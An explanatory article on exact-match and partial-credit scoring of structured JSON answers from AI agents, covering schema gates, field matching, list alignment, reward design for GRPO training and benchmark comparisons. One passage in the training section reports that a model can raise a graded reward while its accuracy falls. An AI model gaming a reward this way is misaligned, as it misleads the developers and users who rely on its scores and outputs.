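# Exact-match and partial-credit scoring of structured agent outputs such as JSON answers

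## What are the two ways of scoring a structured answer?

Exact match and partial credit are two ways of scoring an answer that consists of several named fields. Under exact match, the answer scores 1 if every field is right and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is any score that rises with the share of the answer that is correct, so an answer with seven of eight fields right scores higher than one with three right. Developers use both to compare and train AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as a search engine or a database.

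### Structured answers and where agents produce them

A structured answer gives its content as named fields with values instead of running prose. It is usually written in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that nearly every programming language can read. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the standard for the format, allows values to be strings, numbers, true or false, or null for an empty value. A value can also be an object, which is an unordered collection of name/value pairs, or an array, which is an ordered list. Objects and arrays can hold other objects and arrays, so a structured answer can nest to any depth.

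In extraction, the plainest case, an agent reads a document and returns a record. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the most common uses of language models and gives invoices, medical records and database entries as examples. Tool calls have the same form, since the agent names a function and supplies its arguments as fields. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a customer-service test that checks, among other things, whether the agent called the refund tool with an amount of at most 100. An agent may also submit its final answer through a tool. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes an agent that reads press releases from ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, then calls a tool named emit_answer with the date, the province, the type of event and the number of people detained.

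Agent benchmarks have often required plain text rather than a structured answer. *WebArena* (2023), a test of agents that operate websites, compared the agent's final answer with a reference string. Depending on the task, the answer passed if it was identical to the reference, if it contained the reference, or if a language model judged the two equivalent. *WebChoreArena* (2025) kept the same three checks. Such strings have no marked parts to count. Measuring how much of an answer is right makes sense only when the answer has named fields, because a scorer can then look up each value separately.

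A schema specifies which fields an answer must have and their types. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a schema as a list of rules that sorts JSON documents into valid and invalid ones. A validator applies those rules using only the schema and the document, so it cannot catch a wrong value of the right type. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the source text supports the occupations "country music artist" and "composer", but a model returns "American country music artist" for the first. This output is wrong even though it passes every schema check.

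To catch such an error, the scorer must compare the output with a reference, called the gold answer. Gold answers take a long time to produce. Annotators for *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) spent 67.9 hours on 35 PDF documents containing 12,867 values in total, and seven company filings took 56 of those hours. Gold answers can also contain errors. Singh and colleagues estimated from random samples that about 3% of their text records still contained an error after people and a language model had reviewed them, and they corrected the errors they found.

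### One invoice, two scores

Take an invoice from a paper supplier. The gold answer is this record:

```
{
  "supplier": "Harlow Paper Ltd",
  "date": "2026-03-14",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "total": 1280.00,
  "lines": [
    {"item": "copy paper", "quantity": 40},
    {"item": "toner", "quantity": 6}
  ]
}
```

A leaf is a single value at the end of a path through the record. The total is a leaf, and so is the quantity on the second line, whose path is "lines", the second entry, then "quantity". The record has eight leaves, four at the top level and two in each of its two lines.

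Suppose an agent returns the same record with a total of 1208. Field accuracy, the simplest form of partial credit, is the share of gold leaves whose predicted value is correct:

field accuracy = correct gold leaves / all gold leaves = 7/8 = 0.875

Exact match is 1 if the whole answer equals the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0, the same score an agent would get if all eight leaves were wrong. Whether 0.875 or 0 is the fairer score depends on how the record will be used. Someone who wants to know which supplier sold the toner can use the record as it is, but an accounts department that pays the total automatically will pay the wrong amount.

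The two rules also treat extra fields differently. If the agent gets all eight leaves right but adds a ninth field, such as a discount that isn't on the invoice, the record no longer equals the gold answer and exact match falls to 0. Field accuracy stays at 8/8 because its denominator includes only the gold leaves.

The term "exact match" is confusing because field accuracy also relies on exact comparison, one leaf at a time. Singh and colleagues call their version of field accuracy Value Accuracy and describe it as "exact leaf-value match"; they call exact match on the whole record Perfect Response. "Pass rate" is also confusing, because in *ExtractBench* it counts the fields that pass, so a high pass rate does not mean many records were entirely correct.

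### When two values count as equal

Both scores depend on how equality is defined. It is sensible to parse both JSON texts first and compare the resulting values. Comparing the texts character by character, the crudest option, would fail an agent for writing the currency before the date or indenting with tabs, though neither changes the content. Singh and colleagues sort the keys of both records, at every level, before testing for equality.

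Dusseault and colleagues define when two parsed values are equal. Objects are equal if they have the same keys with equal values, in any order. Numbers are equal if they have the same mathematical value, so 1280 equals 1280.00. Strings must match character for character, and arrays must match item for item, in order. For the invoice, this definition gives some results that a bookkeeper would find odd. A total of "1280" in quotation marks is a string and does not equal the number 1280. An agent that lists the toner before the copy paper produces a different array, even if nobody cares about the order of the lines. A scorer who wants to ignore the order has to align the lists before comparing them.

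Strict equality is often too strict for the values as well. A borrower may appear as "ABC Corp" in one place and "ABC Corporation" in another, so Ferguson and colleagues give each field in the schema its own test. Codes must be identical, amounts may differ by a small tolerance, and names must have the same meaning. Exact match then requires every field to pass its test. Simpler scorers instead normalise both values, which means cleaning them up in a fixed way before comparing them, for example by lower-casing them or replacing a known variant spelling.

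*Reward design for RL* gives an example from the Afghan press releases in which the agent answered "paktia" for the province, the usual spelling, but the gold answer was "paktya", a variant found in 197 of the dataset's 4,822 records. The other four fields matched. Without normalisation, the bad gold value reduces a correct answer's score to 0.8 by field accuracy, which marks only that field wrong, and to 0 by exact match, which rejects the whole record.

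### Evaluation and reward

A score becomes an evaluation when someone uses it to describe a system or compare it with others, without changing the system. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides such a test into tasks, trials and graders. A task has inputs and criteria for success, a trial is one attempt at the task, and a grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. In Anthropic's post, a task with several graders can use a binary rule, where all of them must pass, a weighted rule, where the combined score must reach a threshold, or a mixture. A weighted rule still ends in pass or fail, but it can pass an answer with mistakes in it, such as the invoice with the wrong total when the threshold is 0.8 on field accuracy.

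A score becomes a reward when a training procedure uses it to make some outputs more likely and others less. The same code can compute a score for either evaluation or training. *Reward design for RL* uses the result of its scoring function directly as the reward. The function first applies a gate, a check that sets the whole score to zero if the output isn't a JSON object, and otherwise returns the fraction of fields that match the gold answer. A reader can discount a misleading score from a badly chosen evaluation, but training on a badly chosen reward changes the model itself, which then keeps producing whatever scored well.

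### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The model being trained is called the policy, and here it can be treated as a probability distribution over outputs. Given the invoice, it might produce the correct record 25% of the time, a record with a wrong total 40% of the time, and other records the rest of the time. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout and receives a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and samples again.

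In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes the core of the adjustment as a product of two factors. The first is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled output more likely. The second is a number for how good the output was. The weights move in the first factor's direction if this number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The raw reward could serve as the number, but most methods use the advantage, which is how far the reward lies above or below an average. Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy and leaves their expected direction unchanged, as long as the average does not depend on the attempt being scored.

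The methods differ in where the average comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the critic. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task, 64 per question in that paper, and takes the group's own mean reward as the average. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

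A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The table gives the numerator of the formula for four attempts at the invoice under each scoring rule. The mean reward is 0.75 under field accuracy and 0.25 under exact match.

| Rollout | Field accuracy | Distance from mean | Exact match | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight leaves right | 1.000 | +0.250 | 1 | +0.75 |
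| Total wrong | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Date wrong | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Six leaves wrong | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.25 |

Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the distances but doesn't change their signs. So in this group, the record with the wrong total becomes more likely if the reward is field accuracy and less likely if it is exact match. The outcome also depends on the other records in the group. If the other three were perfect, this record would have a negative advantage under either rule. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights. *GRPO without the maths* (2026) points out that this happens on tasks that are too easy. It also happens on tasks where every rollout scores 0.

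As Lambert explains, GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token (a word fragment in the model's text) in an output. When the record with the wrong total has a positive advantage, the update reinforces both the correct supplier and the incorrect total. A partial-credit score shows how many fields were right, but not which ones. Training can tell the right fields from the wrong ones only by comparing many rollouts, some with the total right and some with it wrong.

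GRPO has spread from mathematics to agent tasks. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), for example, applies it to function calling. It is no longer the automatic choice for very long tasks, though returning a record from a single document is much shorter. The Chinese developer z.ai, quoted in *GRPO without the maths*, went back to PPO with a critic for its model GLM-5.2 because long runs broke up into varying numbers of pieces, which a group comparison handles poorly.

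### The choice of rule

Training studies have used both all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares the two on short text answers, giving partial credit for overlapping words. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a document-reading model, was trained to turn charts into JSON using a reward that rises with the number of fields whose values match.

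This literature tends to recommend partial credit for training. *SEVA* (2026), on an agent that checks factual claims and answers in JSON, reports that five to seven of every eight rollouts scored zero under a binary reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends replacing a pass/fail reward with a graded one, so that two wrong attempts can receive different scores. It also warns that a model can increase a graded reward without becoming more correct. In the guide's own run, the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

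An accounts department that needs the whole invoice to be right would still want to evaluate by exact match. Together with the advice on training, this leads to the common recommendation to train with partial credit and evaluate by exact match. The recommendation assumes that a model rewarded for individual correct fields will also produce more records without any error. Theory and training experiments both bear on whether this is true and which rule suits which use, but the experiments disagree.

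## How is partial credit computed for a nested answer?

A scorer turns a nested answer into one number in six steps. It parses the text, checks the result against the schema, breaks the record into separate fields, pairs predicted fields with gold ones, compares their values and combines the outcomes. Benchmarks differ at every step, and some of these differences can change the same invoice's score from 1 to 0. Singh and colleagues give equations for the whole sequence in their Structured Output Benchmark (SOB), so this section compares other benchmarks with SOB.

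### Parsing and the schema check

Suppose an agent returns the invoice with all eight values right but leaves a comma after the last line. Standard JSON does not allow that comma, so a strict parser rejects the whole record. Ferguson and colleagues give an unreadable record zero on every field, and a trailing comma accounted for 31 of the 103 invalid outputs in their tests. The field-matching metric of Galtea, an evaluation platform, is more lenient about surrounding text and extracts a JSON object from a code block or the middle of a sentence. If it finds no object, it skips the test case and reports no score. Skipping raises the average. For two perfect invoices and one unreadable reply, the mean is 0.67 if the reply counts as zero and 1.0 if it is skipped.

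After parsing comes the schema. Singh and colleagues combine both checks in a gate that they call the hardening factor:

h = parses as JSON × has an object or list at the root × satisfies the schema

Each factor in h is 0 or 1, and h multiplies the content scores, so a single violation sets them all to zero. An agent that writes the total as the string "1280", where the schema requires a number, scores 0 for the whole invoice. Without h it would score 0.875, because seven of the eight leaves still match.

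*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting records from images (and a different one from SOB), reports schema validity separately, and a record that fails the check can still earn credit for its fields. The gate, which gives invalid records no credit, better models a pipeline that rejects them automatically, since such a pipeline receives none of their correct values. Separate figures are more useful for finding out what an agent gets wrong.

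### What counts as one field

To break up the record, Singh and colleagues list the path to every leaf, numbering list items from zero. The invoice gives these eight paths:

```
supplier
date
currency
total
lines.0.item
lines.0.quantity
lines.1.item
lines.1.quantity
```

Let G be the set of gold paths, |G| the number of paths in it, P the set of predicted paths, and O the set of paths in both G and P. Before any gate is applied, Value Accuracy is field accuracy with strict comparison, which is the number of paths in G where the predicted value equals the gold value, divided by |G|.

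Galtea's metric scores top-level keys instead of leaves and compares each key's value as a whole. The invoice has five such keys, so one wrong quantity fails the entire "lines" field and gives a score of 4/5. Getting all four values in the lines wrong gives the same score.

Feng and colleagues count containers as well as leaves, and a container matches only if everything in it matches. By their pseudocode, the invoice has twelve units: eight leaves, two lines, the list of lines and the record. A wrong quantity therefore loses four units, because its line, the list and the record also fail to match.

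*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026), a software library for comparing JSON records, averages scores level by level. With equal weights, each of the five top-level fields contributes a fifth of the total score. The four values inside "lines" share one of those fifths, so each contributes a twentieth.

| Unit | Total wrong | One quantity wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves (Singh and colleagues) | 7/8 = 0.875 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
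| Top-level keys (Galtea) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Leaves and containers (Feng and colleagues) | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Average level by level (Drchal) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Under the third rule, an agent that misreads the total scores higher than one that misreads a quantity, but under the fourth it scores lower. Both rankings depend on how deep in the record the schema's designer put each field, not on how serious each error would be for the accounts department.

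### Missing and extra fields

Suppose the agent gets the whole invoice right and then invents a third line, for two boxes of staples. Field accuracy ignores additions, so it stays at 1.0. To register the extra line, a scorer has to look at the predicted paths too. Singh and colleagues do this with Structure Coverage, which is the F1 score of the two sets of paths. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted paths that are in the gold answer) and recall (the share of gold paths that are in the prediction):

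Structure Coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|O| / (|P| + |G|)

Eight of the prediction's ten paths are in the gold answer, so precision is 0.8. Recall is 1, and Structure Coverage is 16/18, or 0.89.

The same F1 also drives a second gate, which multiplies Value Accuracy. For text records it is all-or-nothing: 1 if the F1 is at least 0.95, otherwise 0. The invented line therefore takes Value Accuracy from 1.0 to 0. Records from images and audio, where the source text may be noisy or very long, get a softer version:

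gate = min(1, (F1 / 0.90)²)

Under the soft gate, the invoice with the invented line keeps 0.975.

The hard gate is severe on small records. With ten or fewer gold leaves, one missing leaf brings the F1 below 0.95. If the agent omits the total and the schema permits that, the F1 is 14/15, or 0.93, and Value Accuracy is 0. If the agent gives a wrong total instead, every path is present and Value Accuracy is 0.875, so a wrong value scores far better than a missing one. The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. Singh and colleagues list them among their limitations as fixed choices whose effect they did not test separately.

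Counting paths also doesn't account for whether the source contained the value. To handle this, Ferguson and colleagues label each field present if it holds a value, null if the record explicitly marks it as empty, or missing if the record does not mention it. Suppose the schema also asks for a purchase order number, which this invoice lacks, so the gold answer has null there. An agent that returns "PO-1147" has invented a value, which Ferguson and colleagues call a hallucination. Leaving out the total is an omission. They class a total of 1208 as an accuracy error.

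Some scoring methods count invented values separately from omitted ones because an invention can put false information into a company's systems, while an omission loses true information. A single combined score would hide the difference. Drchal's library, for example, gives a field 0 by default if only the output or only the reference answer has a value for it.

The explicit null also lets field accuracy detect an invented value. The invoice now has nine gold leaves, and the invented order number lowers the score to 8/9. If the gold answer had left the field out, the invented number would not have lowered the score. But nulls also give credit to an agent that extracts nothing. If the schema had eight optional fields that this invoice leaves empty, an agent that returned null for every field would score 8/16 without reading the document.

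When a schema requires a field and doesn't allow null, Feng and colleagues tell the model to fill in a missing value with a placeholder, such as "#" for text, 0 for a number and 1 January 1970 for a date. This keeps the record valid, but a missing total then looks the same as the total of a free order.

### Pairing the items of a list

A path such as "lines.0.item" contains the line's position, so flattening compares each predicted line with the gold line in the same position. If the agent lists the toner before the copy paper, all four values in the lines count as wrong and field accuracy drops to 4/8. Singh and colleagues intend this, arguing that order is part of the answer for receipt lines, speaker turns and timeline events, but they concede that their method over-penalises lists whose order doesn't matter.

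A more serious weakness is that one error can make correct lines count as wrong. If the agent skips the first of fifty different lines, the other forty-nine each move up a place and the scorer compares them with the wrong reference lines. The agent then gets roughly the same score as one that misread every line. The table below gives field accuracy for the two-line invoice under position pairing and two alternatives.

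| Agent's lines | By position | Best match, any order | Best match, order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines swapped | 4/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 |
| First line omitted | 4/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| Invented line placed first | 4/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Invented line placed last | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

The "any order" column uses optimal one-to-one matching. The scorer computes the similarity between every gold line and every predicted line, then chooses the pairing with the highest total. For the swapped invoice, pairing copy paper with copy paper scores 1, as does pairing toner with toner, while the crossed pairs score 0. The correct pairing therefore totals 2 and the crossed pairing 0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of filled-in government forms, uses it to pair table rows by the number of fields that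 agree, so a model may read the rows in any order.

Simpler tools pair items greedily, taking the best available partner for one item at a time. This can lower the score when lines resemble each other. Suppose an invoice lists copy paper twice, with quantities 40 and 6, and the agent returns 6 and 41. A greedy scorer that starts with the gold 40 finds both returned lines equally good, because each matches only on item name, and may choose the 6. The gold 6 is then paired with the 41, so only the two item names match and the answer gets 2 of 4 leaves. The optimal pairing matches the two 6s and gets 3 of 4.

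Drchal uses optimal matching and also makes unmatched items count:

list score = sum of the similarities of matched pairs / (matched pairs + missing items + extra items)

With the invented line for staples, the list scores 2/3. Users can leave missing or extra items out of the denominator, which is useful when an agent is free to add items.

Because optimal matching picks the pairing with the highest total, it tends to favor the agent. Suppose an agent omits the toner and invents six staplers. The algorithm pairs the staplers with the toner because both quantities are 6, so field accuracy is 7/8, the same as if the agent had only misread one product name. Stickler, a library from Amazon's AWS Labs that Drchal describes, avoids this by rejecting pairs below a similarity threshold and counting them as false detections.

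Fuzzy comparison of values also causes trouble when the scorer pairs items. *STAR-OPD* (2026) covers extracting opinions from reviews, where each item has a target, an aspect, a sentiment and the phrase that expresses the opinion. The scorer compares phrases by character overlap, and a phrase that starts one word earlier could change which items it pairs. The paper therefore leaves the phrase out of the matching and checks it only afterwards. This makes the pairing more stable, but the scorer can't distinguish two items that differ only in the phrase when it matches them, so it could pair them incorrectly and mark both wrong.

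Matching in any order is unsuitable for rankings or the steps of a plan. For such lists, Drchal requires matched items to appear in the same order on both sides but allows gaps between them (the "order kept" column of the table). When the two lines are swapped, only one of them can be matched, because matching both would break the order. When the first line is missing, the remaining lines still match, whereas pairing by position would misalign them. Optimal matching takes time that grows with the cube of the list's length, but Drchal considers this harmless because lists in practice are short.

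Ferguson and colleagues use a language model as a judge to pair the items. The judge receives the gold items, the predicted items and the criteria for each field, and returns the matched pairs, the gold items that the agent missed and the predicted items with no match. The scorer computes precision, recall and F1 from these, then checks the fields of each matched pair. A judge can recognise that "A4 copier paper, white" and "copy paper" are the same product, which a count of identical fields may miss. Drchal objects that a judge costs money on every call, can return different verdicts on the same input, tends to favour answers because of their position or length, and gives an auditor little to check. Long lists also have to go to the judge in batches because its context is limited.

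*SCRIBES* (2025), a paper on extracting facts from web pages, combines the two methods. An algorithm pairs the items by character similarity, and a model then classifies each pair as a true match or not. The model's task is small and easy to inspect, but it receives only the final pairs, so it cannot fix a bad pairing.

Arbitrary identifiers are a problem for all of these methods unless the scorer treats them specially. In Drchal's example, an organisation chart numbers its employees from 1 to 6 and uses those numbers to record who mentors whom. If an agent numbers the employees from 90, a direct comparison marks every mentorship wrong, though the chart is otherwise the same. Drchal's library first pairs the employees by name and role, then uses those pairs to match the new numbers to the old ones before checking the mentorships. Two of the employees are engineers called Dave, and the library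 tells them apart by who mentors them.

### Comparing two values

Once the scorer has a pair of leaves, it has to decide whether they agree, and possibly how closely. Value Accuracy allows no difference at all. Singh and colleagues add a softer score, Faithfulness, which counts the words that two values share. They lower-case both values, strip punctuation and articles, and compute for each gold leaf

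token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in gold value + words in predicted value)

Faithfulness is the mean score over all gold leaves, with missing leaves scored as 0, and it is subject to the same gates as Value Accuracy. If the supplier is "Acme Limited" and the agent returns "Acme Ltd", the two values have two words each and share one, so token F1 is 0.5, while exact comparison gives 0. In the running invoice example, "Harlow Paper Limited" for "Harlow Paper Ltd" scores 0.67.

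Shared words are a poor guide to meaning, so the formula can score a wrong answer above a right one. Two model answers from SOB's meeting transcripts show this. In one, the gold value for a product's target market was "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35", which is wrong but scores 0.57. In the other, the gold value was "December 1st" and the model returned "First of December", which is right but scores 0.40.

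Barzelay and colleagues measure near-misses by characters. Their secondary score uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This suits typing errors and badly scanned letters, but not dates. If the correct date is "2026-03-14", the answer "2026-03-15" scores 0.9 because nine of its ten characters match, even though a payment based on it would carry the wrong date.

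Ferguson and colleagues write the test for each field into the schema, as an annotation that names a metric. The scorer walks through the schema, the gold answer and the prediction together, applying the metric it finds at each point. The built-in metrics include exact match for codes, case-insensitive match for units, and edit distance for fields prone to typing errors. Amounts match if they are within 0.1%, and a judge model decides whether two texts have the same meaning. Users can add instructions for the judge, for example that "Inc" and "Incorporated" are the same.

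For the invoice, one might choose the judge for the supplier, case-insensitive text for the currency and the tolerance for the total. An agent that returns "Harlow Paper Limited", "eur" and 1279.50, with the rest correct, should then pass on all eight leaves. The same record scores 5/8 by Value Accuracy. A tolerance of 0.1% is 1.28 euros on this invoice, but 2,000 euros on an invoice for two million. Galtea's rule for numbers lets the user set a fixed margin such as 0.01, which fits payments better. Galtea also has a rule that reads dates as calendar dates, so "14 March 2026" matches "2026-03-14" and the following day does not. This rule also needs a setting, because 01/02/1980 is in January or February depending on the country.

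Thresholds turn a graded comparison back into pass or fail, and a small difference between thresholds can change the result. "Harlow Paper Limited" has twenty characters, four more than "Harlow Paper Ltd", so the two names have a similarity of exactly 0.8 if the scorer divides the number of inserted characters by the longer length and subtracts the result from 1. Ferguson and colleagues accept a fuzzy text field with a similarity of at least 0.8, but Feng and colleagues require more than 0.8, so the same name passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

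A scorer can also vary the score with closeness instead of applying a threshold. One of Drchal's options for numbers is 1 / (1 + difference). A quantity of 5 instead of 6 scores 0.5, and so does a total of 1279 instead of 1280, although the second error is relatively much smaller. If the schema recorded the total in cents, the same one-euro error would be a difference of 100 and score about 0.01.

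### Weights and averages

Leaves can be weighted by importance when their scores are combined. A user who cares most about the amount could give the total a weight of 4 and every other leaf a weight of 1. A wrong total then lowers the invoice's score to 7/11, or 0.64, while a wrong currency lowers it only to 10/11, or 0.91. *LitXBench* (2026), on extracting experiments from scientific papers, weights whole categories. Measurements, judged the most important thing to extract, make up 0.50 of the overall score, process conditions 0.20, and materials and microstructures 0.15 each. Such weights are judgements, and they can still overstate an answer's value. Even if the total carried half the weight, an invoice with only the total wrong would score 0.5 for a user who cannot use it at all.

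There are two common ways to average scores over a set of records. A per-record average computes a score for each record and takes the mean. A pooled average divides the number of correct leaves in all records by the total number of leaves. Suppose an agent gets all eight leaves of an invoice right and half of the 392 leaves of a catalogue. The per-record average is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The pooled average is (8 + 196)/400, or 0.51, which is close to the catalogue's score of 0.5 because the catalogue contains most of the leaves.

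*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) defines its field accuracy as a pooled figure, and so do Feng and colleagues. Ferguson and colleagues also pool, and their results show the effect most clearly. One of their five schemas, for company filings, has 369 fields and accounts for 84% of all field evaluations. No model produced a valid record for it, so the overall pass rate is 4.6%, compared with 28.0% when the filings are excluded. A reader who sees only the overall rate will underestimate how the models do on the other four kinds of document.

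The count includes each schema field only once, so a list of a hundred citations counts as one field. Research papers make up about 3% of the evaluations on this count, but would make up about 16% if it included every gold value.

Singh and colleagues average per record, but give simple schemas a weight of 1, medium ones 2 and hard ones 3, because production work mostly involves complex schemas. Their overall ranking combines text, image and audio in proportion to the total weight of each. Since the benchmark has 5,000 text records and 324 others, text makes up 93% of the weight for most of the scores. A model could do very badly at extracting from meeting transcripts and its ranking would hardly change.

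### How exact is exact match?

Exact match avoids the problem of averaging because every record counts once, whatever its length, but it still depends on most of the earlier choices. The strictest version is SOB's Perfect Response, which is 1 only if the two records are identical after their keys are sorted. A swapped line, an extra key or "Limited" instead of "Ltd" gives 0.

Feng and colleagues also require the whole record to match, but even their "exact" version is looser. It normalises strings before comparing them and checks only the keys in the gold answer, so an agent that adds an invented discount in a new field to a correct invoice still gets a full match, as they acknowledge in their limitations. An invented third line in the invoice's list fails, because lists must have the same length and agree position by position. The invoice with the swapped lines fails for the same reason,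 but it would pass under a rate of perfect documents computed after aligning the rows, as Barzelay and colleagues do.

A language model labels each gold field as exact, fuzzy or ignore. Fields labeled "ignore" don't count toward the score. They are optional fields that have little to do with the user's request, such as the visual style of a screenshot when the user asked about its content. "Fuzzy" is for values that aren't printed in the image, such as a point on a line chart without numbers. In the fuzzy version of the score, a number in such a field passes if it is less than 5% off. That tolerance is reasonable for reading a chart, but on the invoice it would accept a total of 1230, which would underpay the supplier by 50 euros. A total of 1208 would just fail, at 5.6% off.

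These details, like the variant spelling of Paktia, affect exact match more than partial credit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Feng and colleagues tested, switching from exact to fuzzy comparison raised the share of matching fields from 71.5% to 73.1% and the share of fully matching records from 11.4% to 18.9%.

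## How far apart are the two scores on real systems?

Suppose an agent gets each field right with probability p, and a mistake in one field makes mistakes in the others neither more nor less likely. It then gets all n fields of a record right with probability

exact-match rate = pⁿ

At 95% per field, only 36% of 20-field records are fully right. The two scores separate quickly as records get longer:

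| Field accuracy | Fully right, 8 fields | Fully right, 20 fields | Fully right, 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 27% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 37% |

To get 95% of 20-field records fully right, the agent would need 99.7% per field.

These figures are only a reference point, because the exact-match rate also depends on how mistakes are spread across records. An agent with 95% field accuracy on 20-field records makes one mistake per record on average. Its exact-match rate is 0% if every record contains exactly one mistake, but 95% if all the mistakes fall in 5% of the records and those records are wrong in every field.

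### Why errors cluster

Real errors tend to cluster, mainly because some documents are harder than others. Suppose half of a company's invoices are clean printouts, on which the agent gets 99% of fields right, and half are poor scans, on which it gets 91%, for an average of 95%. If each invoice has 20 fields, the agent gets every field right on 82% of the printouts and 15% of the scans, or 48% of all invoices. If it were 95% accurate on both kinds, that figure would be 36%.

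A single error can also make several fields count as wrong. This can happen when the output skips a line and the scorer pairs lines by position, or when the output fails a required schema check.

Differences in accuracy between fields can widen the gap between the two scores. If an agent always gets 19 fields right and always gets the twentieth wrong, perhaps because the gold answers use a spelling it never produces, field accuracy is 95% and exact match is 0%.

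*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, by Goh and Mueller of Cleanlab, provides data to test the formula. After finding many wrong gold answers in every public dataset they examined, they wrote or corrected four datasets and ran five models on them. Each cell below gives field accuracy, then the share of records with every field right, both in percent.

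| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial texts (7 fields) | 92.2 / 58.0 | 94.9 / 70.0 | 91.9 / 55.7 | 88.7 / 42.2 | 93.5 / 62.4 |
| Personal data (56 fields) | 96.6 / 26.0 | 97.9 / 46.0 | 97.3 / 33.0 | 97.2 / 30.0 | 97.9 / 44.0 |
| Insurance claims (4 fields) | 75.0 / 33.3 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 75.8 / 30.0 | 77.5 / 40.0 | 77.5 / 30.0 |
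| Data tables (7 fields) | 86.3 / 45.0 | 95.6 / 76.0 | 82.9 / 28.0 | 94.4 / 72.0 | 96.4 / 77.0 |

On the financial texts, the independence formula is accurate to within two percentage points for all five models. It predicts 69% for GPT-5, which achieved 70%. On the personal data, its predictions are 10 to 16 percentage points too low for all five models. It predicts 30% for GPT-5, which achieved 46%.

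GPT-5 makes about 1.2 mistakes per record on the personal data. Since 46% of the records have no mistakes, the rest must average about 2.2. One likely reason is that the 56 fields are categories of personal information, so a value in the wrong category counts as two mistakes. For example, an agent that puts an exam date under date of birth leaves one field empty and wrongly fills another.

Correct nulls also inflate field accuracy on the personal data. In Goh and Mueller's example record, 52 of the 56 fields are null, so an agent that returned only nulls would get 93% of the fields right.

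### Level on fields, apart on whole records

Two models with the same field accuracy can differ widely in how many usable records they produce. The clearest cases come from the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB), in which Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on questions about Wikipedia passages (5,000 records), PDF pages (209) and meetings (115). The models received the PDFs and meetings as text, so the scores don't depend on how well they read images or understand speech. The team also switched off step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it.

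| Model | Value Accuracy | Perfect Response |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.801 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.798 | 0.469 |
| Interfaze-Beta | 0.795 | 0.480 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.442 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.773 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5 | 0.769 | 0.398 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.667 | 0.362 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview are almost level on values, but Gemini returns a perfect record nearly nine percentage points more often. The two columns average slightly different data, since Value Accuracy covers all three sources and Perfect Response leaves out the meetings. This makes little difference because the meetings carry only about 2% of the weight. If every meeting record counted as a failure, GPT-5.4's Perfect Response would fall from 0.469 to 0.458. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini remains on the Wikipedia records alone, where GPT-5 scores 0.795 on values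 and 0.412 on perfect records, and Gemini scores 0.800 and 0.501.

Part of the explanation is that more of Gemini's lost values are in records that fail outright. About 4.9% of its Wikipedia records fail the schema check and lose all their fields, compared with 1.2% of GPT-5's. Gemini's valid records are more accurate, with a Value Accuracy of 0.84 against 0.80 for GPT-5 when each model's score is divided by its share of valid records.

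Wording seems to explain some of the remaining gap. On Faithfulness, which gives credit for shared words, both models score 0.89 after the same division. GPT-5's valid answers therefore contain about as much of the right text as Gemini's, but fewer of them match the gold answer exactly. For a user who accepts "American film director" where the gold answer has "American", the difference between the models would be smaller than the difference in their Perfect Response scores.

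The order of the models also depends on which score is used. GPT-5.4 comes first in SOB's overall ranking, third on Value Accuracy and sixth on Perfect Response. The overall ranking is based on the average of seven metrics. Four of them measure only structure, such as whether the record parses and has the right paths, and GPT-5.4 does best on those.

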